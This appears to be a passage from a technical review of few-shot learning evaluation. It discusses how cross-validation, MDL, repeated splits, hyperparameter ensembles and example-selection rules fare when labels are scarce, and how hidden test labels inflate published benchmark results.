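Cross-validation with five examples means putting four in the prompt, recording the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeating this with each example held out in turn. With minimum description length (MDL), the model predicts the first answer with no examples in the prompt, the second with one, and so on. Perez and colleagues averaged both measures over all 120 orders of the five examples. They used probabilities because counts of correct answers out of five would often tie.

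The task was to complete factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was ___" for 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 candidate wordings for each. The experiments covered nine language models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the full GPT-3. The wordings selected with cross-validation and MDL scored 5 to 7 points below the wording with the best test accuracy, closing only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average wording only about 56 percent of the time, and in about a quarter of cases it lowered accuracy by roughly 13 percent. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation consistently improved the results.

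The second experiment was on ADAPET, whose developers had chosen its settings with validation labels. Perez and colleagues considered four stopping points and four values for the share of words that the method hides during training, 16 combinations in all. They used FewGLUE and three other sets of 32 examples per task. These are the average scores over the eight SuperGLUE tasks:

| How the settings were chosen | Average score |
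|---|---:|
| Worst combination | 69.4 |
| Average combination | 73.9 |
| MDL | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Best combination, using held-out labels | 77.2 |

Without the held-out labels, ADAPET lost between 2 and 10 percent across tasks, and neither criterion did better than picking a combination at random. This overstates the loss somewhat, because the same labels were used to choose the best of 16 combinations and to score it. Luck therefore inflates the 77.2 score to some extent, especially on CB, which has 56 items.

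Perez and colleagues also point out that ADAPET's average falls below PET's published 74.1, and they conclude that hidden labels had given a false appearance of progress. The scores show that ADAPET's lead was not secure, but not that PET is better, because PET's published score comes from one example set and PET's settings never went through the same test.

### Why a few labels make a poor validation set

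Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested whether someone with one small example set can tell how accurate their classifier is. They gave each estimator only the 25 labelled images of a five-class, five-shot task, then compared its estimate with the classifier's accuracy on a much larger test set.

Five-fold cross-validation was the least bad method. Its estimates were close to the true accuracy when averaged over many tasks. For ProtoNet, a nearest-average classifier, on CIFAR-FS, the mean estimate was 70.1 percent and the mean true accuracy was 71.7, but the estimate for an individual task was off by 8.7 points on average. In 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and algorithm, the average error was between 8.7 and 14 points. On miniImageNet, another benchmark of small photographs, even the best combination missed by more than ten points about half the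 time. Much of this error is unavoidable, because accuracy measured on 25 right-or-wrong answers has a standard error of about nine points when the true accuracy is 70 percent.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, has an extra weakness because the held-out example always belongs to the class with the fewest remaining examples. With five images per class, for instance, holding out a snail leaves four snails and five images of every other class. For the meta-learning algorithm MAML on CIFAR-FS, the leave-one-out estimate of accuracy was 16.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, when the true accuracy was 69.5 percent.

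A biased estimate could still rank methods correctly if it were wrong by the same amount for all of them. But the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at most about 0.4. Shimabucoro and colleagues also used the estimates to pick one of five algorithms for each task:

| | CIFAR-FS | miniImageNet | Meta-Album |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single algorithm, used throughout | 72.1 | 66.1 | 59.4 |
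| Picked per task by five-fold cross-validation | 72.4 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Picked per task by bootstrap | 73.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| Picked per task by test accuracy | 80.1 | 71.4 | 63.5 |

On two of the three datasets, choosing an algorithm separately for each task did worse than using one good algorithm throughout. A researcher could identify that algorithm from results on earlier tasks, but not from a single example set. The bottom row shows how much a researcher could gain by using test labels to choose the algorithm, and that gain is also partly luck.

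Selection works much better when there is only one number to set and its effect is smooth. Li and colleagues studied classifiers that blend CLIP's text description of each class with the average of its labelled images, using a single ratio to set the weight of the images. Ratios chosen by leave-one-out on the example set alone scored within 0.9 points of the best ratio for the test set, on average over ten datasets and five pretrained models. These tasks also tend to have many classes, which gives leave-one-out more predictions to use. With four images for each of the 101 dishes in Food-101, it has 404 predictions rather than 25.

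The same experiments suggest that the focus on hidden labels was misplaced. CLAP and LP++, two methods that train a simple classifier on CLIP's image features and need no validation data, beat the blend even when the blend's ratio was chosen on the test set. CLAP led by an average of 1.9 points and LP++ by 1.5.

### Repeated splits in FewNLU

Zheng and colleagues accept that a few-shot method needs some labels for choosing settings, and try to get more out of them. Their procedure for FewNLU, called Multi-Splits, has five steps:

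1. Take all the labelled items for the task, 64 in the main experiments. Split them at random into 32 for training and 32 for validation, and repeat this to get four different splits.
2. For each combination of settings, train on each of the four training halves and score the result on the matching validation half.
3. Average the four validation scores and keep the combination with the highest average.
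4. To benchmark the method, run the four models already trained with that combination on the test set, and report the mean and standard deviation.
5. To build the best classifier for actual use, retrain with that combination on all 64 items.

To compare ways of splitting labelled examples into training and validation sets, Zheng and colleagues ran PET with the language model DeBERTa under different combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the number of training steps and the wording of the prompt. For each way of splitting, they calculated the rank correlation between validation and test scores across these combinations.

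| Strategy | Training items per run | Validation items per run | Correlation | Test score of chosen settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-Splits | 32 | 32 | 0.72 | 79.0 |
| Bagging (training items drawn with repeats) | 32 | over 32 | 0.67 | 77.6 |
| Cross-validation, four folds | 48 | 16 | 0.44 | 78.7 |
| MDL | 44 on average | 8 | 0.37 | 77.0 |

In cross-validation, adding folds makes each validation set smaller. With Multi-Splits, a researcher can add splits to reduce noise without shrinking the validation sets. The correlations are averages over seven tasks, and the values for individual tasks differ widely. For cross-validation, the correlation was slightly negative on BoolQ, and for Multi-Splits it was only 0.40 on WSC.

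Raising the correlation from 0.44 to 0.72 improved the test score by only 0.3 points. One reason may be that cross-validation trains on 50% more items. Another may be that recognising terrible settings, which is easy, raises a correlation computed over all combinations, while the final score depends on telling the good settings apart.

The standard deviation in step 4 measures how much the score varies between splits of one labelled set. It probably understates the draw-to-draw spread σ, because all four splits come from the same 64 items and any two training halves share 16 items on average.

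### What changed in the re-evaluation

When Zheng and colleagues retested published methods this way, the largest change was on COPA, where PET's score with ALBERT fell from 95.0 to 81.75 percent. But PET rose by three points on RTE and by 1.5 on WiC. ADAPET and P-tuning switched order on COPA and WiC, as described in the section on shared example sets.

These changes may not come from the example set alone, because the retest replaced the whole procedure at once. The retest also left out PET's training on unlabelled data, but that is unlikely to explain the fall on COPA, since the score for a version of PET that uses unlabelled data fell almost as far, from 95.0 to 84.0.

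The retest also shows that a ranking of methods on one pretrained model may not hold on another, even under the same careful procedure. With ALBERT, ADAPET led PET by 3.7 points on average. With the larger DeBERTa, ADAPET averaged 79.01 and PET 79.00.

### Fixing the settings or averaging over them

If a few labels are not enough to choose the settings well, the easiest alternative is to fix every setting in advance. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) did this for several ways of adapting CLIP, taking values from the original papers and code. But settings fixed in advance can still depend on extra labels. The value for CLIP-Adapter was the best one its developers had found on ImageNet, so on ImageNet it is a tuned setting. For this reason, Perez and colleagues advise against reusing settings tuned on the same benchmark.

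Fixed settings may also work badly for some draws. Luo and colleagues searched for the best settings on ten one-shot tasks from the satellite dataset EuroSAT. The best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the pretrained part of the model varied by a factor of 25. Some of this variation is noise in the search, but a poor learning rate could cut accuracy from over 60 percent to around 20. Cross-validation doesn't help here, because holding out a class's only labelled image would leave none for training.

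FewTrans therefore averages over a grid of settings. Luo and colleagues first find settings that work well on a separate dataset, then build a grid around them, with learning rates five times higher and five times lower and several training lengths. They train one model for each point on the grid, add up the scores that these models give to each class, and take the class with the highest total. No label from the target task influences the grid. These are the average one-shot accuracies over 50 tasks for the image model DINOv2-small:

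| | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worst single setting | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Average of nine single settings | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Best single setting | 71.0 | 61.9 |
| Combined predictions, varying learning rates | 70.2 | 63.4 |
| Combined predictions, varying training length too | 70.7 | 63.3 |

On EuroSAT, the combined prediction scores within one percentage point of the best single setting, even though three of the nine settings score below 46 percent. Picking one of the nine at random would give an average of 60 percent.

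The objection is that this scores an ensemble rather than the method as people use it. A user who trains one model on EuroSAT might get anything from 42 to 71 percent, and the ensemble's score of 70.2 doesn't show that range. On Aircraft the ensemble beats every individual setting, so its score is not an estimate of what good tuning would achieve. The ranking of two methods could also change because one gains more from averaging than the other.

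Luo and colleagues reply that sensitive methods are still penalized, because their bad settings make the combined prediction worse. They found a correlation of 0.38 between a method's sensitivity to its settings and the gap between its best single setting and the ensemble. This relationship is weak and accounts for about 14 percent of the variation. The ensemble score is a fair basis for comparing methods if users will also train the whole grid, which can mean 27 models per task. For other users, papers also need to report the average and worst scores across single settings.

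### Choosing examples as part of the method

Someone with a budget for 32 labels can often choose which items to label. A rule for choosing them is a method like any other, and it may well beat random choice. Trying 50 random sets and publishing the one with the highest test score is best-of-many reporting. The two practices can look identical in a paper because both produce a list of 32 items and a good result.

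Searching with test labels can produce very large gains. Agarwal and colleagues found such gains in a study of sensitivity and reported them as a sensitivity result. Others have used favourable examples in ordinary comparisons. According to *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, one rival model's published results came from an optimised set of examples that its developers reused for every test item.

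Chang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *The SelectGen Challenge*, set rules for a competition to select training examples for text generation tasks, such as summarising articles. Entrants may look at all the training inputs but none of the reference texts, because in practice people choose what to annotate before they annotate it. They then receive the reference texts for the *K* items they selected. *K* is between 50 and 2,000 and includes the items used for validation as well as training.

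Entrants submit working code and the items it selected. The organisers run the code and train the same language model on every selection, using the same tuning procedure. If the code selects items partly at random, the organisers run it five times and combine the results. In a separate category for the best achievable output, entrants may submit a set they found by repeated trial, but they must say so.

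These rules prevent most abuses, but a score can still depend on a lucky choice of unlabelled pool. All five runs use the same pool, and a selector that does well on it may do worse on another. As with retrieved examples, a researcher has to draw new pools and repeat the selection on each.

Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning*, compared 23 selection strategies on tasks with five classes and five examples per class. They ran each strategy ten times and repeated everything on five splits of the data with newly chosen pools. For methods that update a model's parameters, most strategies did no better than random choice. Prompted language models benefited more. A weighted combination of strategies raised accuracy by up to 2.5 points on average for prompted models and 1.8 for models with updated parameters. The advantage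 was largest with very few examples and had disappeared by about 30 to 40 per class.

The selection strategies could use far more labels than "five-shot" suggests. Most of them need to know the labels of the items they choose from, and the pools held up to 200 labelled items per class. A five-class task with 25 examples could therefore draw on 1,000 labels, and the researchers used a further labelled set to choose and weight the strategies. They acknowledge this and note that only three of the strategies would work with an unlabelled pool.

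They also tried smaller pools. Prompted models kept most of the benefit with 50 labelled items per class, and trained models kept most of it with 20. With ten, the benefit shrank by 20 to 40 percent. But someone who has 20 labels per class doesn't need to discard 15 of them. The trained methods in the same experiments did best with about 20 examples per class, so the natural comparison for a selector that uses 20 labels is a method that trains on all 20.

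A fair test of a selector that uses labels needs two baselines on each newly drawn pool. The first trains on five random items per class and shows whether the selection rule improves on random choice. The second may use every label the selector used to choose its examples, in whatever way works best, and shows whether selection was a good use of those labels. For a selector that uses only unlabelled inputs, the first baseline is enough, provided the selector and the baseline get the same total number of labels for training and validation.
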